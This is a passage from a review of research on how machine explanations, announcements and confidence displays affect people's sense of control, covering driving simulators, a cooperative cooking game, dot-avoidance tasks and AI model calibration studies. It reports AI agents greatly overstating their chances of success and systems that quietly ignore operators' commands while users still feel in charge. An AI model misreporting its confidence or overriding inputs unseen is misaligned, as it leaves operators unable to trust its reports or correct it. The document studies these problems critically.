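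An announcement can increase an operator's actual control only if it comes early enough and the operator can act on it. Only one of the driving experiments met both conditions, and it did not measure participants' sense of control.

| Experiment | Notice before the act | What the driver could do | Felt control or agency measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okitsu and colleagues | None, as the voice began with the manoeuvre | Nothing, as her controls were disconnected | Yes |
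| Koo and colleagues (2014) | About 1 second | Steer, while the car braked automatically | No |
| Du and colleagues, "before" drive | 7 seconds | Nothing, as the researchers had told her not to take over | No |
| Du and colleagues, "permission" drive | 7 seconds, then a question | Refuse | No |

A useful next experiment would give every driver the same seven seconds' notice but let only half of them cancel the manoeuvre. Some manoeuvres would have to be ones that drivers had good reason to reject. If both groups felt equally in control, the feeling would depend on the notice, and a designer could learn little from it about whether the cancel button mattered. If the group with the button felt more in control, the feeling would at least reflect a power they really had.

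Some actions are too urgent to announce in advance. A car braking for a child cannot wait even the 1.3 seconds that the Tokyo system took to announce hard braking. A planned lane change usually leaves plenty of time, and a designer who has the car announce it only as the wheel turns takes away the driver's chance to object.

The wording matters too. "Changing lanes" tells the driver what to expect, but not whether or how she can refuse. If braking cancels the manoeuvre, the message or her training has to make that clear, and braking has to cancel it every time. Otherwise she may learn to treat the announcements only as a few seconds' notice of manoeuvres she can't stop.

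## Explaining the goal as well as the next step

The message "Changing lanes" tells the driver what the car will do but not why. The car may be passing a lorry, making room for traffic joining the motorway or getting ready for a fork two kilometres ahead. Unless she knows which, she can't tell whether the car will move back afterwards or whether she will miss her exit. The French reviewers want a system to communicate its overall goal as well as its next step, and they base this on Elisabeth Pacherie's model of how people control their own actions.

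### Three levels of intention

Pacherie (2008) set out the model in *The phenomenology of action*, and Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) returned to it in *Intentions*. The model distinguishes three kinds of intention, each controlling action at a different level. A distal intention is the overall goal, which is abstract and useful for planning. A proximal intention is the step a person chooses by fitting the goal to what she perceives around her. A motor intention is the detailed movement that carries out the step. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) gives the example of someone who wants a pen from her desk. Her distal intention is to get a pen, her proximal intention is to take a particular pen, and her motor intention is the movement for grabbing it.

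Each level of intention limits the options at the level below but doesn't determine which one is chosen. A driver who finds her usual road blocked takes another road to the same destination, so her proximal intention changes while her distal intention stays the same.

Pacherie also proposed three corresponding ways of feeling in control, which *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (2021) lists as the senses of motor, situational and rational control. A driver could lose any of them during the overtaking manoeuvre. If the car pulls out with a jerk, the movement feels wrong. If it pulls out smoothly in front of a motorcycle, the step doesn't suit the situation. If it overtakes perfectly but carries her past her exit, the step doesn't serve her goal. When the movement feels wrong, people mainly notice that something is wrong, whereas in the other two cases they also notice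 what it is. This suggests that verbal explanations suit the situational and rational levels better, because an operator can say what she objects to there.

A car has no mind, but it can still have intentions in the limited sense that Le Guillou and colleagues use. They follow Pacherie in treating an intention as a representation of a goal or state that exists before the behaviour starts. Software that first picks a route, then a manoeuvre, then a path along the road has such representations at all three levels. For the overtaking car, they might look like this:

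| Level | What the software has settled | Message to the driver | Objection she could raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal | Reach the airport by 17:40 | "Keeping to 17:40 arrival." | "I'm not in a hurry." |
| Proximal | Overtake this lorry once the van behind has passed | "Overtaking lorry after van." | "There's a motorcycle behind the van." |
| Motor | Steer 2 degrees to the left and accelerate from 85 to 110 km/h over six seconds | "Steering 2° left. Accelerating to 110." | "Not so fast." |

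The motor message is the least useful of the three because the car would be well into the movement before the driver understood the numbers. A line on the display tracing the car's path would work better.

The other two messages complement each other. The proximal message prepares the driver only for the next few seconds. The distal message helps her predict steps that the car hasn't announced. If the car is overtaking to keep to an arrival time, it will probably overtake the next slow lorry too, but not one that is going fast enough. However, the distal message doesn't tell her when anything will happen, so if she heard only that, she would still be surprised when the car pulled out. If predictability supports the sense of control, a message that combines both, such as "Overtaking lorry after van, to arrive by 17:40", should support it better than either half alone.

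### Separating goal and step in a simulated car

A French research project called SAGAS set out to test this idea. Its premise, as Chambon describes it in *Sense of Agency in an Automated Society*, is that designing a machine around the hierarchy of intentions would make working with it more like acting with another person, and so improve the user's sense of agency. The project also aimed to find ways of monitoring a driver's sense of agency during a drive. It began in September 2022 with €371,237 of public money for four years.

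*Sense of Agency in Human*, a conference poster on human-AI interaction by Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023), reported an early result from a simulated autonomous driving experiment. Participants' implicit sense of agency was highest when the car explained both its proximal and its distal intentions. Pacherie was one of the researchers, so this was not an independent test of her model.

*Aligning Minds and Machines* (2026) reports a fuller study of simulated autonomous driving. Participants either controlled the vehicle themselves or had an AI system assist them. The researchers also varied how far the system's choices conflicted with participants' intentions, and whether the explanation covered the proximal intention, the distal intention, both or neither. They measured felt control with ratings and the implicit sense of agency with intentional binding.

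Participants felt significantly less control when the AI assisted them. Explanations restored part of this feeling, especially when they combined the goal with the next step. This supports goal explanations more directly than the announcement experiments do, because the researchers varied the goal and the next step separately and asked about control. But the abstract gives only the direction of the effects, so "partly" could mean that a combined message restored most of the lost feeling or very little of it. A designer with limited display space would need to know which.

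A combined message also contains more information than either of its parts, so participants may have felt more in control because they learned two things instead of one, whether or not one of them was the goal. A researcher could check this by comparing "Overtaking lorry, to arrive by 17:40" with a message of equal length that gives two steps and no goal, such as "Overtaking lorry, then moving back in". If participants felt more in control with the first message, the difference would be due to the goal itself.

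The two reports also favour the combined explanation on different measures, the poster on implicit agency and the later abstract most clearly on ratings. It would be reassuring if the measures agreed in a single experiment, but Le and colleagues found that they can diverge. The ratings are the better evidence here because an explanation might strengthen binding merely by making events more predictable.

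Houdoyer's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Aligning Minds and Machines*, which shares its main title with the driving study, pursues the project's other aim. After three experiments with electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG), she trained neural networks on continuous recordings to identify which level of automation and which explanation a participant was experiencing. Such a network could help a car monitor its driver without interrupting to ask for ratings. But it could identify the condition without detecting how much control the driver feels, because reading a message or keeping the hands still may change the signals for reasons unrelated to agency. To show that the network detects felt control, a researcher would have to test whether it predicts differences in ratings between trials with the same automation and the same message.

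### When the outcome contradicts what the driver declared

In the driving study, explanations helped less when participants had declared an intention and the outcome did not match it.

An explanation can change what a driver expects but not what she wanted. Suppose she has told the car that she wants to leave at the next exit. The car displays "Staying in lane, to arrive by 17:40" and drives past the exit. She may feel less bewildered because the display let her predict this, but the outcome is still not the one she intended.

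*Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* reports the opposite case. When participants slowed down to avoid a collision, an assistant made the car slow down faster. They drove better and kept their sense of agency. The paper attributes this to the assistant sharing their intention, and adds that people seldom credit themselves with better performance when what they see and feel differs greatly from what they intended or predicted.

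Losing control of the goal may also be more serious than losing control of the details. Limerick and colleagues describe work by Kumar and Srinivasan in which control over the detailed movement didn't affect people's sense of agency once they controlled the goal. Because those people had control of the goal, the finding doesn't prove that control over details can't compensate for losing it. But it would help explain why knowing the next step does little to reassure a driver when the car has ignored their chosen destination.

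Timing is another possible reason. A driver hears the message before the manoeuvre but usually rates her control after seeing how it ended. *Forced Yet Free* (2026), a paper on how magicians steer people's choices, cites an experiment by Oishi and colleagues in which feedback about success or failure changed people's later judgements of agency, even though the action was almost identical. It also cites a 2026 study by Saad and colleagues in which achieving the goal contributed strongly to the sense of agency. Missing the exit might therefore undo a feeling of control that the explanation had supported a minute earlier. If so, drivers who rated their control halfway through the manoeuvre, before they knew the outcome, should benefit from explanations as much in conflicts as in agreement.

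Declaring an intention may make a mismatch harder to overlook. A driver with no particular plan can adopt the car's plan when she hears it, but one who has just said "next exit" can't easily do that, and a goal explanation makes it plain that the car is pursuing something else. Yet engagement in the task also had an advantage, as *Aligning Minds and Machines* reports that explanations strengthened "predictive integration" (presumably the link between action and outcome that binding is used to measure) when participants were more mentally involved. A driver who states her plans may pay closer attention to the explanation and so find more in it to object to.

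A result from the Tokyo driving simulator study appears to contradict these findings: announcements increased drivers' sense of agency even though the system always chose the manoeuvre they had not chosen. Pacherie's levels of intention may explain both results. The Tokyo system served the drivers' distal intention, to avoid a crash, and went against only their proximal intention, the choice of manoeuvre. In the French study, the outcome itself contradicted what participants had declared. Perhaps an explanation can reconcile an operator to a different way of getting what she wants, but not to getting something else. An experiment could test this by having the car sometimes reach the driver's destination by an unexpected road, and sometimes follow the expected road but drive past the destination.

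A weaker effect in conflicts isn't necessarily a fault in the explanation. The driver who misses her exit because the car didn't follow her input has little actual control, and she ought to notice. A message that made her feel as much in control as when the car does follow her input would hide a problem she may need to act on. The goal message is still useful if it comes before the exit and she can change the goal. When she sees "Keeping to 17:40 arrival", she can correct that one wrong assumption, and the car should then stop attempting the unwanted manoeuvres that follow from it. Otherwise, she would have to cancel them one at a time.

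### A cooking partner that displays its intentions

Researchers at ONERA tested intention-based explanations in a task where both partners work throughout, unlike in an automated car, where the person mostly watches. They used a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. To make a soup from two onions and a tomato, someone has to carry the ingredients to the pot one at a time, start cooking, fetch a dish and take the soup to the serving area. The team has 50 seconds to serve as many soups as it can, so the cooks need to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

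Each participant controlled one cook, and a simple planning program controlled the other. Half of the participants also saw which recipe the program's cook was working on and what it would do next. Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, in *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation* (2023), report three experiments with this game:

| Participants | What the experiment added | Effect of displaying the intentions |
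|---|---|---|
| 60 | – | More trust and a higher rating of the partner's contribution, but no reliable change in score |
| 68 | The participant could pass items to the partner | More trust and more passing, but a lower score |
| 100 | In half of the games, only the participant could reach some ingredients | More felt responsibility in those games, and ratings of control that followed success and fluency more closely |

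In Le Guillou and colleagues' first experiment, people played 50 games and then responded to 23 statements about their partner. The researchers rotated the kitchens between blocks of ten games so that participants couldn't simply learn the layouts.

The increase in trust was moderate. Based on the published test statistic, a randomly chosen participant who had seen the intentions would report more trust than one from the other group about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. For the partner's perceived contribution, the figure is 66%. The reported p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which check only for an increase. With a two-sided test, the p-value for trust would be about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Trust was higher again in the second experiment (p = 0.047). Two borderline results that agree are more convincing than one, but they are not strong evidence.

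The display's effect on behaviour is harder to interpret. In the first experiment, participants who saw the intentions pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, such as putting an onion in the pot. Le Guillou and colleagues think the participants were adapting to their partner's plans, not just standing back and letting it work. The second experiment supports this, because participants who saw the intentions spent a larger share of their actions passing things to the partner (p = 0.003), which is the clearest statistical result of the series.

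The partner was not good enough to justify this cooperation. In the first experiment, teams scored more when the participant pressed more keys, and less when participants thought the partner had contributed more. Le Guillou and colleagues infer that people did better by working on their own than by trying to coordinate with it. Handing such a partner an onion may mean the team makes one fewer soup, which would explain why the display lowered scores in the second experiment. Berberian and colleagues blame the weak partner for the lack of benefit and find it remarkable that people still cooperated with it once it communicated.

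Le Guillou's doctoral thesis, *Explicabilité de l'agent artificiel* (Aix-Marseille Université, 2023), reports that improving the partner's performance reduced the display's effects on both behaviour and participants' impressions. This could be because people can see for themselves that a good partner is worth working with. But it also means that the display increased trust more when the partner performed worse and trust was less warranted.

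### Felt control in the kitchen

In the first two experiments, Le Guillou and colleagues used the partner's perceived contribution as a stand-in for acceptability, reasoning that people who accept a system are willing to hand control to it. They did not ask participants how much control they felt. The display raised the partner's perceived contribution more than its measured contribution. Participants felt they had given their partner more control than they actually had.

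That result fits poorly with the proposal that explanations make systems acceptable by strengthening the operator's sense of agency. The sign of greater acceptability was that participants gave the machine more of the credit. They could still have felt in command, as a head chef may while others do the cooking, but the questionnaire could not establish this.

In the third experiment, participants rated on a five-point scale after each game how much control they had felt and how responsible they felt for the game's success. Participants who saw the intentions reported more control after more successful games and less after games in which the interaction had not gone smoothly. Berberian and colleagues do not report that the display increased felt control overall.

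Berberian and colleagues conclude that explanations made the experience of control more reliable, which may mean that the display improved calibration without raising average felt control. But success is not the same as control, as the "magic" rounds in Metcalfe's game showed. The display might have helped participants better understand what they could influence, or it might have strengthened the ordinary habit of judging control by results.

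Some features of the game favour the first interpretation. Because the partner was weak, success probably depended largely on what the participant did, so a good score was better evidence of her control than a good trip would be in a car that drives itself well. Fluency is also more closely related to control than the score is. A cook whose partner keeps getting in her way can't carry out her plans, so it makes sense for her to feel less in control even if the soup gets served.

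The responsibility ratings also partly fit this interpretation. The display increased felt responsibility in the games where only the participant could reach some of the ingredients. The team could not have completed the recipes without her, so she had a great deal of influence over the result with or without the display. The display may have helped her see how the partner's work depended on hers.

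To test whether the ratings reflected actual control, researchers would have to vary control and success separately. For instance, the partner could serve plenty of soup in some games whatever the participant did, and in others only if she supplied the right ingredients at the right time. If ratings stayed high in the first kind of game, they would reflect success rather than control.

Another weakness of comparing ratings between groups is that one person's 4 for control may be another's 3. With 30 people in each group of the first experiment, such differences can hide a real effect or exaggerate a small one. Each participant either saw the intentions in every game or never saw them, so nobody could compare the two versions, but this also removed the temptation to give each version a different score. An experimenter could keep some of that advantage and still compare each person's ratings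 over time by having everyone play first without the display and then adding it for only half of them.

### Which level makes the difference

In the three experiments in the table, participants saw the different levels of intention together, so the results can't establish whether the recipe, the next action or the planned movement caused the increase in trust.

In another of Le Guillou's experiments, according to Aix-Marseille Université, the display no longer improved participants' impressions of the partner when it showed only proximal or only motor intentions. It also no longer reduced performance, though participants still behaved more cooperatively.

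The university's summary does not describe a version that showed only the goal, so knowing a partner's goal might be enough to produce the trust, or people might need to see how the goal connects to the next action. The driving study did include a goal-only explanation, and the combination restored felt control better than the goal alone, which makes the second possibility more plausible. But trust in a cook is different from felt control over a car, and the driving study had no motor explanation.

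The kitchen results also suggest that what operators like can conflict with what helps them. When the display showed all the levels, people trusted their partner more, but at least one group scored lower. When it showed only a single lower level, they cooperated with no drop in score but no gain in trust. The fuller display may have lowered scores because reading it took attention away from cooking, or because it led people to plan around a partner that was too slow to do its part. The designer should shorten the display in the first case, and improve the partner or reveal how poor it is in the second.

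Le Guillou and colleagues expect distal intentions to become more important as tasks become more complex. In the game, a cook's next action is only a few steps away from a finished soup, so it reveals much about the goal. In a search-and-rescue operation, their example of a harder task, a robot that turns left at a junction could be looking for survivors, avoiding a weak floor or returning to charge its battery. Announcing the turn would help a rescuer get out of the robot's way, but she would need to know the robot's goal to decide whether to search the right-hand corridor herself.

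## Showing the system's confidence and the options it rejected

A driver can know that her car is about to overtake a lorry, and why, without knowing how likely the car is to be right. The car may have a clear view of the lane behind, or it may be relying on a dirty rear camera. A confidence display, which shows how sure the system is of an option, would help her tell these cases apart. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* suggests attaching a confidence figure to each intention a system announces, to show how likely that intention is to achieve its goal.

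The figure could increase her actual control by telling her when to step in. She can't check everything, so she should check when an error is likely enough or costly enough:

check if (1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of checking

If missing an exit would delay a driver by 20 minutes, and looking at the map is as bad for her as a one-minute delay, she should look whenever the car is less than 95% sure that it can overtake and still make the exit. A display that also gives figures for the rejected options shows her what else the car could do. If it shows "Overtake 55, stay behind 45", she can see that her own preference could reasonably decide between them.

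It is less obvious why the figure would make her feel in control. The French reviewers think it makes choosing easier, and people tend to feel more in control after an easy choice. But learning that the car is unsure could unsettle her.

### Avoiding a cloud of dots

Quentin Vantrepotte and colleagues tested the idea in *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022). Participants briefly saw a cloud of dots, some drifting together to the left or right and the rest moving at random. They had to avoid the drifting dots by pressing the correct arrow key. In some trials they chose the direction themselves, and in others the system imposed one. One version of the system displayed its confidence in each direction, from 0 to 100, and the other did not.

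The researchers measured the sense of agency with ratings and intentional binding. When the system's confidence was displayed, participants had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decision and performed better. They also found the system more acceptable, but said they had put less control into the task. The effects were probably modest, since the team used this experiment to plan its next one around an effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

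Participants also had a stronger sense of agency when the choice was imposed, the opposite of the result of Berberian's autopilot experiment. The researchers attribute this to the lighter mental load. However, participants' sense of agency also rose when the dots were harder to read. The team had not expected this, and it fits poorly with their explanation.

### Was it the confidence or the advice?

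Because good results inflate ratings of control, the better performance could explain the higher ratings. Another problem is that the display also gave advice. A participant who saw "left 80, right 20" learned which direction the system would choose, whereas a participant choosing without the display got no help. Both versions revealed the system's choice only when it imposed the direction. In that case, the display added only the system's confidence.

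A follow-up study by Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, helps separate these effects. The analysis covered 34 people, who worked with systems that were less reliable than they were, about as reliable or more reliable. This time the researchers measured agency only by binding, before participants learned whether the choice was correct. The table shows how much participants underestimated the delay between pressing the key and hearing a tone, with larger numbers indicating stronger binding. The figures for displayed confidence are calculated from the published averages.

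| | Confidence hidden | Confidence displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses | 121 ms | 153 ms |
| System imposes the choice | 156 ms | 147 ms |

Binding was stronger with the display when it also gave advice, but not when it added only the system's confidence. The abstract reports a stronger sense of agency with the more explicable system, but the display had no significant overall effect on binding. The evidence that showing the system's confidence itself makes people feel in control is therefore weak.

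Success doesn't explain the binding results either. When the system displayed its confidence, participants underestimated the delay by 184 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 121 with the most reliable one, even though they chose correctly more often with the latter. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that the display showed people when to put more effort into the task. That would be useful, but binding would then reflect people's effort rather than their sense of control.

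Participants were also slightly more satisfied with the system when it displayed its confidence (59.6 against 55.3), mainly because they were more forgiving of the least reliable system. They found the most reliable system the most acceptable, even though it produced the weakest binding. The team had expected acceptability to fall when the sense of agency fell.

### What people gain by sharing confidence

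The idea of displaying confidence draws heavily on research on pairs of people. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) briefly showed pairs two images, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the other patches. Each person decided alone which image contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. In the first experiment, with 15 pairs, the joint decisions were more accurate than the better member's individual decisions.

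The researchers compared several models of what the partners might be telling each other. The one that fitted best assumed that they shared only how confident they were. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities to contrast, the model predicts that the pair can at best achieve

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2

Two people with sensitivities of 1 and 0.9 could reach 1.34 together, well above either alone. But with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 they would reach only 0.92, so the better one should decide alone. Deciding together helps only when the weaker partner is more than about 41% as sensitive as the stronger one. The model predicts a loss below that point because a poor observer can be as confident as a good one, so the poor observer's judgment is given too much weight.

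Bahrami and colleagues tested the prediction by secretly adding noise to one partner's images. Most pairs whose sensitivities differed by more than the break-even ratio did worse than their better member. In another experiment, the benefit of working together disappeared when partners could see each other's choices but not discuss them. Pairs still benefited when they could talk but never learned the right answers.

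By analogy with human pairs, a confidence display should help most when the system and its operator are about equally good at the task. *Does interaction matter?*, a 2014 study, found that following the more confident person worked as well as discussion when partners were about equally reliable. When their reliability differed, discussion worked better because people took into account how credible their partner's confidence was. An operator can't question a percentage this way and has to learn from experience how far to believe it. People may be slow to learn this. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes studies by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence even when it was misleading, and did worse than individuals.

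### How a miscalibrated display misdirects the operator

A system's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the choices it marks "60%" turn out to be right. Suppose a system proposes 100 routes for search drones, of which 25 are bad, and marks each route either 60% or 90%. The operator checks every route marked 60%, finds all the bad ones in that group, and approves the routes marked 90% without checking them.

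| Display | Routes marked 60% | Routes marked 90% | Bad routes caught | Bad routes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 50, of which 20 bad | 50, of which 5 bad | 20 | 5 |
| Overconfident | 20, of which 8 bad | 80, of which 17 bad | 8 | 17 |
| Underconfident | 80, of which 23 bad | 20, of which 2 bad | 23 | 2 |

The routes and the operator's skill are the same in both cases. The overconfident display shows 90% confidence for 30 of the doubtful routes, and the operator misses more than three times as many bad routes as with the calibrated display. She also has less to do and may feel that everything is under control.

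The underconfident display looks best until she runs short of time. It makes her check 57 good routes. If she can check only 50 routes, she will catch about 14 bad ones on average, compared with 20 using the calibrated display. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports a user study in which overconfidence led people to follow wrong advice and underconfidence led them to reject good advice. Both errors reduced how much the AI improved their accuracy.

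Besides being calibrated, confidence scores need to show which routes are more likely to be bad. A display that marked all 100 routes 75% would be perfectly calibrated, since 75 of them are good, but the operator wouldn't know which ones to check.

The calibrated row of the table comes from an experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The system always recommended one vehicle. About half of the students also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they knew meant 60% or 90%. The two groups therefore differed only in whether they saw the system's confidence, a comparison that the free-choice trials with dots lacked.

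The confidence information made no overall difference. Students' d′, their ability to tell good recommendations from bad, was 1.98 with it and 1.99 without. They did respond to it:

| System's stated confidence | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% |

Stating the system's confidence changed how willing students were to agree with it, but not how well they judged. Showing how the system had scored each vehicle was more useful and raised sensitivity (d′) from 1.81 to 2.15. The scores helped students accept good recommendations but did not help them reject bad ones.

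The drone operator gains from a calibrated display because she uses it to choose which routes to check, whereas the students had up to 25 seconds for every mission. Confidence information may matter more when operators can't check everything, though even then they may use it crudely. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study of in-flight icing in which pilots with up-to-date confidence information were less biased towards the automation, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

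### How well AI models judge their own chances

Chatbots and AI agents can state their confidence in words or percentages, and researchers have tested whether the percentages are reliable. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. The score was the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said "25%" would score 0.1875 on average.

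Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which is worse than Google's older 2.5 models, so newer models are not always better calibrated. However, the score mixes calibration with accuracy, so the perfectly calibrated guesser still scores worse than the best models, which answer more questions correctly.

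A model's stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions, where an operator would need it most. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but became more overconfident as questions got harder. Small models' stated confidence can be almost uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

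Long tasks make the problem worse. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted success on 77%. Asking an agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration. It is also unclear what a confidence figure for a single step should measure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that it should be the probability that the whole task will succeed, since several different steps may be correct at any point. An operator could use that figure to judge whether the task is likely to fail, but not to identify which step to change.

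*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models that was nearly independent of the confidence they stated. When the researchers read this signal and adjusted the stated confidence to match it, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. A designer with access to a model's internal workings may therefore get a better estimate of confidence from them than from the model's stated confidence.

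### Comparing the choice with an alternative

A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over another, so it can show the operator what the doubt is about, which a percentage alone doesn't. For example, a car might display "Overtaking, not staying behind: saves 4 minutes, but exit will be tight." A driver who cares more about the exit than the four minutes then has a good reason to disagree, even if the car's confidence that it can overtake safely is 95%.

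The French reviewers see the dot experiment as a step towards this because the system displayed its confidence in the rejected direction as well as the chosen one. They think this can help operators understand a decision and find grounds to challenge it. But with only two directions, the second number adds little if the two sum to 100, because "left 80" already implies "right 20". Neither number explains why the system chose left.

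In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025), Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe a more direct test with medical students and clinicians. They were still collecting data at the time. Each participant diagnoses ten cases. For the first five, an AI system recommends one diagnosis and explains it. For the other five, participants see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification. Some participants get both diagnoses from one system, while others get them from two opposing systems.

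After each set of five, participants answer 22 questions about how far the system influenced them, whether the decisions felt like their own and how responsible they feel. The researchers also score the diagnoses, so the study could show whether contrast helps clinicians feel in control but makes their diagnoses less accurate. But everyone sees the single recommendations first, so practice could produce some of the difference. The competing format also removes the recommendation, so if clinicians feel more in control with it, the reason may be that nobody told them what to choose.

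Explaining why a system is uncertain doesn't necessarily change its users' confidence. In Warren, Sun and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI system that explained its uncertainty, explained its verdict or gave no explanation. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants were more confident when the AI was more certain, but that the type of explanation didn't affect their confidence.

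Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, also found that the AI's confidence had a larger effect than the explanation. They reanalysed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications with an AI's help. Some people saw an explanation of the particular case, which showed the features of the application that had led to the prediction. Others saw a general explanation, which gave rules or a summary of how the model worked. When the AI was right, high confidence raised the share of correct decisions from about 49% to 73% among people who saw the general explanation, and from about 59% to 81% among those who saw the explanation of the particular case. Agreeing with the AI was always correct in these trials, so the figures show that people followed the AI more often when it was confident, but not that they judged its predictions well.

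Cau and Spano found that when the AI was wrong and unsure, explaining the particular case made people who don't enjoy effortful thinking less likely to copy its error, and people who do enjoy it more likely to. This surprising result rests on only 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041. The published percentages also don't match the statistical model. Cau and Spano report that copying in the first group fell from 28% to 11%, but the model's coefficients imply a fall from 81% to 62%. This evidence is too weak to justify tailoring explanations to personality.

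### How many alternatives to show

People feel more agency when they have more options, but each option the system shows takes the operator time to read, and the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of options. Two options allow one comparison, while five allow ten. The French reviewers ask whether the sense of control, acceptability and performance start to decline beyond some number of alternatives. They cite research on causal reasoning in which considering counterfactuals usually helped people, but considering too many made their inferences worse.

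The time available also limits how many options an operator can compare. If a driver gets five seconds' notice and needs two to decide and brake, she has three left for reading. At one and a half seconds per option, she can read the car's choice and one alternative. Someone planning drone routes over several minutes could compare more.

If there is room for only one alternative, an option that differs substantially from the system's choice may be more useful than the one ranked second. If the system's choice is "overtake the lorry now", the second option might be "overtake in ten seconds", which makes no difference to a driver who wants to stay in her lane. "Stay behind" would be more useful to her, even if the system ranks it last. She also has to be able to select it. Otherwise, the display may make her feel that she has a choice when the car will overtake regardless.

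## Whether explanation improves actual control or only the feeling of it

A system can make people feel more in control while ignoring some of their commands, without explaining anything. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square in one corner of a screen. Each press of a left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. The computer carried out every press in half of the trials. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer ignored presses that would have turned it further away.

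In these assisted trials, the computer ignored 31.5% of key presses at the shortest delay and 50.4% at the longest. Yet at the two longer delays, students reached the square faster with the help and rated their control higher than when the computer carried out every press. At the shortest delay, the help changed neither their speed nor their ratings. Only one student noticed what the computer was doing. In a statistical model of the results, better performance accounted for the help's entire effect on felt control.

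Inoue and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017, and a later review by Wen and colleagues reports that the assistance still raised the sense of agency, even in people who knew about it. Telling an operator that a machine is correcting her may therefore not be enough to make her feeling of control match her actual control.

Actual control depends on what a person intends, so the 2015 paper by Wen and colleagues oversimplifies when it describes the students' actual control as reduced by about 42%, the average share of ignored presses. The help made the students better able to reach the square, as they intended, but unable to go anywhere else. A student who changed her mind and headed for another corner would have found that the dot wouldn't turn. A driver could likewise go for months without noticing that her car ignores steering it classifies as a mistake, until she swerves on purpose.

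### Controls that do nothing

People may need little influence to feel in control. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* reports two experiments, each with 30 people, who used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably. They were not told that software was removing a fixed share of their error. People rated their control higher when the software removed 33% of their error than when it removed none, and their ratings began to decline only when it removed more than 90%.

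The researchers suggest that leaving operators a small contribution may be enough to maintain their sense of agency. But when the software removes 90% of the error, a cursor that would have been 50 pixels off centre appears only 5 pixels off, and a deliberate move away from the centre shrinks by the same factor. An operator who disagreed with the software would have a tenth of her normal influence and might still feel in charge. Collier's robot-arm users, by contrast, lost most of their sense of control between 25% and 75% assistance. This may be because they could see the arm leave the direction they had commanded, whereas the cursor users could not see where the cursor would have been without help.

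Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, removed people's influence in most trials. Their 24 participants pressed a key to brake a moving circle so that it stopped in a goal area. The researchers told them that the circle would often stop near the goal whatever they did, and it did so in 90 of every 105 trials. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated their control over these automatic stops at 5.82 on average, only about one point below their rating when the brake worked (6.80).

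When the circle flashed white as participants pressed the key, the rating for automatic stops rose to 6.08. Flashes at random moments lowered it, and in a second experiment a flash from a different object didn't raise it. The increase is small, and participants couldn't be certain which stops were automatic, so some may have given middling ratings because they were unsure. Still, the flash correctly indicated the key press but had nothing to do with braking, and people apparently took it as a sign that the press had worked.

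Luck can also make people feel more in control. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), the target changed colour unpredictably, and a trial counted as successful if the target happened to be white when the participant's dot reached it. Participants felt more in control of the dot in successful trials.

Settings that have no effect can still give writers a sense of control. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, built three AI writing assistants that looked different but worked the same way, continuing the user's story by up to about 100 words. Six of the 18 writers in the study got a version with menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity, none of which affected the text. One writer said being able to change the parameters gave her more control over her work.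 Another noticed that turning the sliders down halfway through made little difference.

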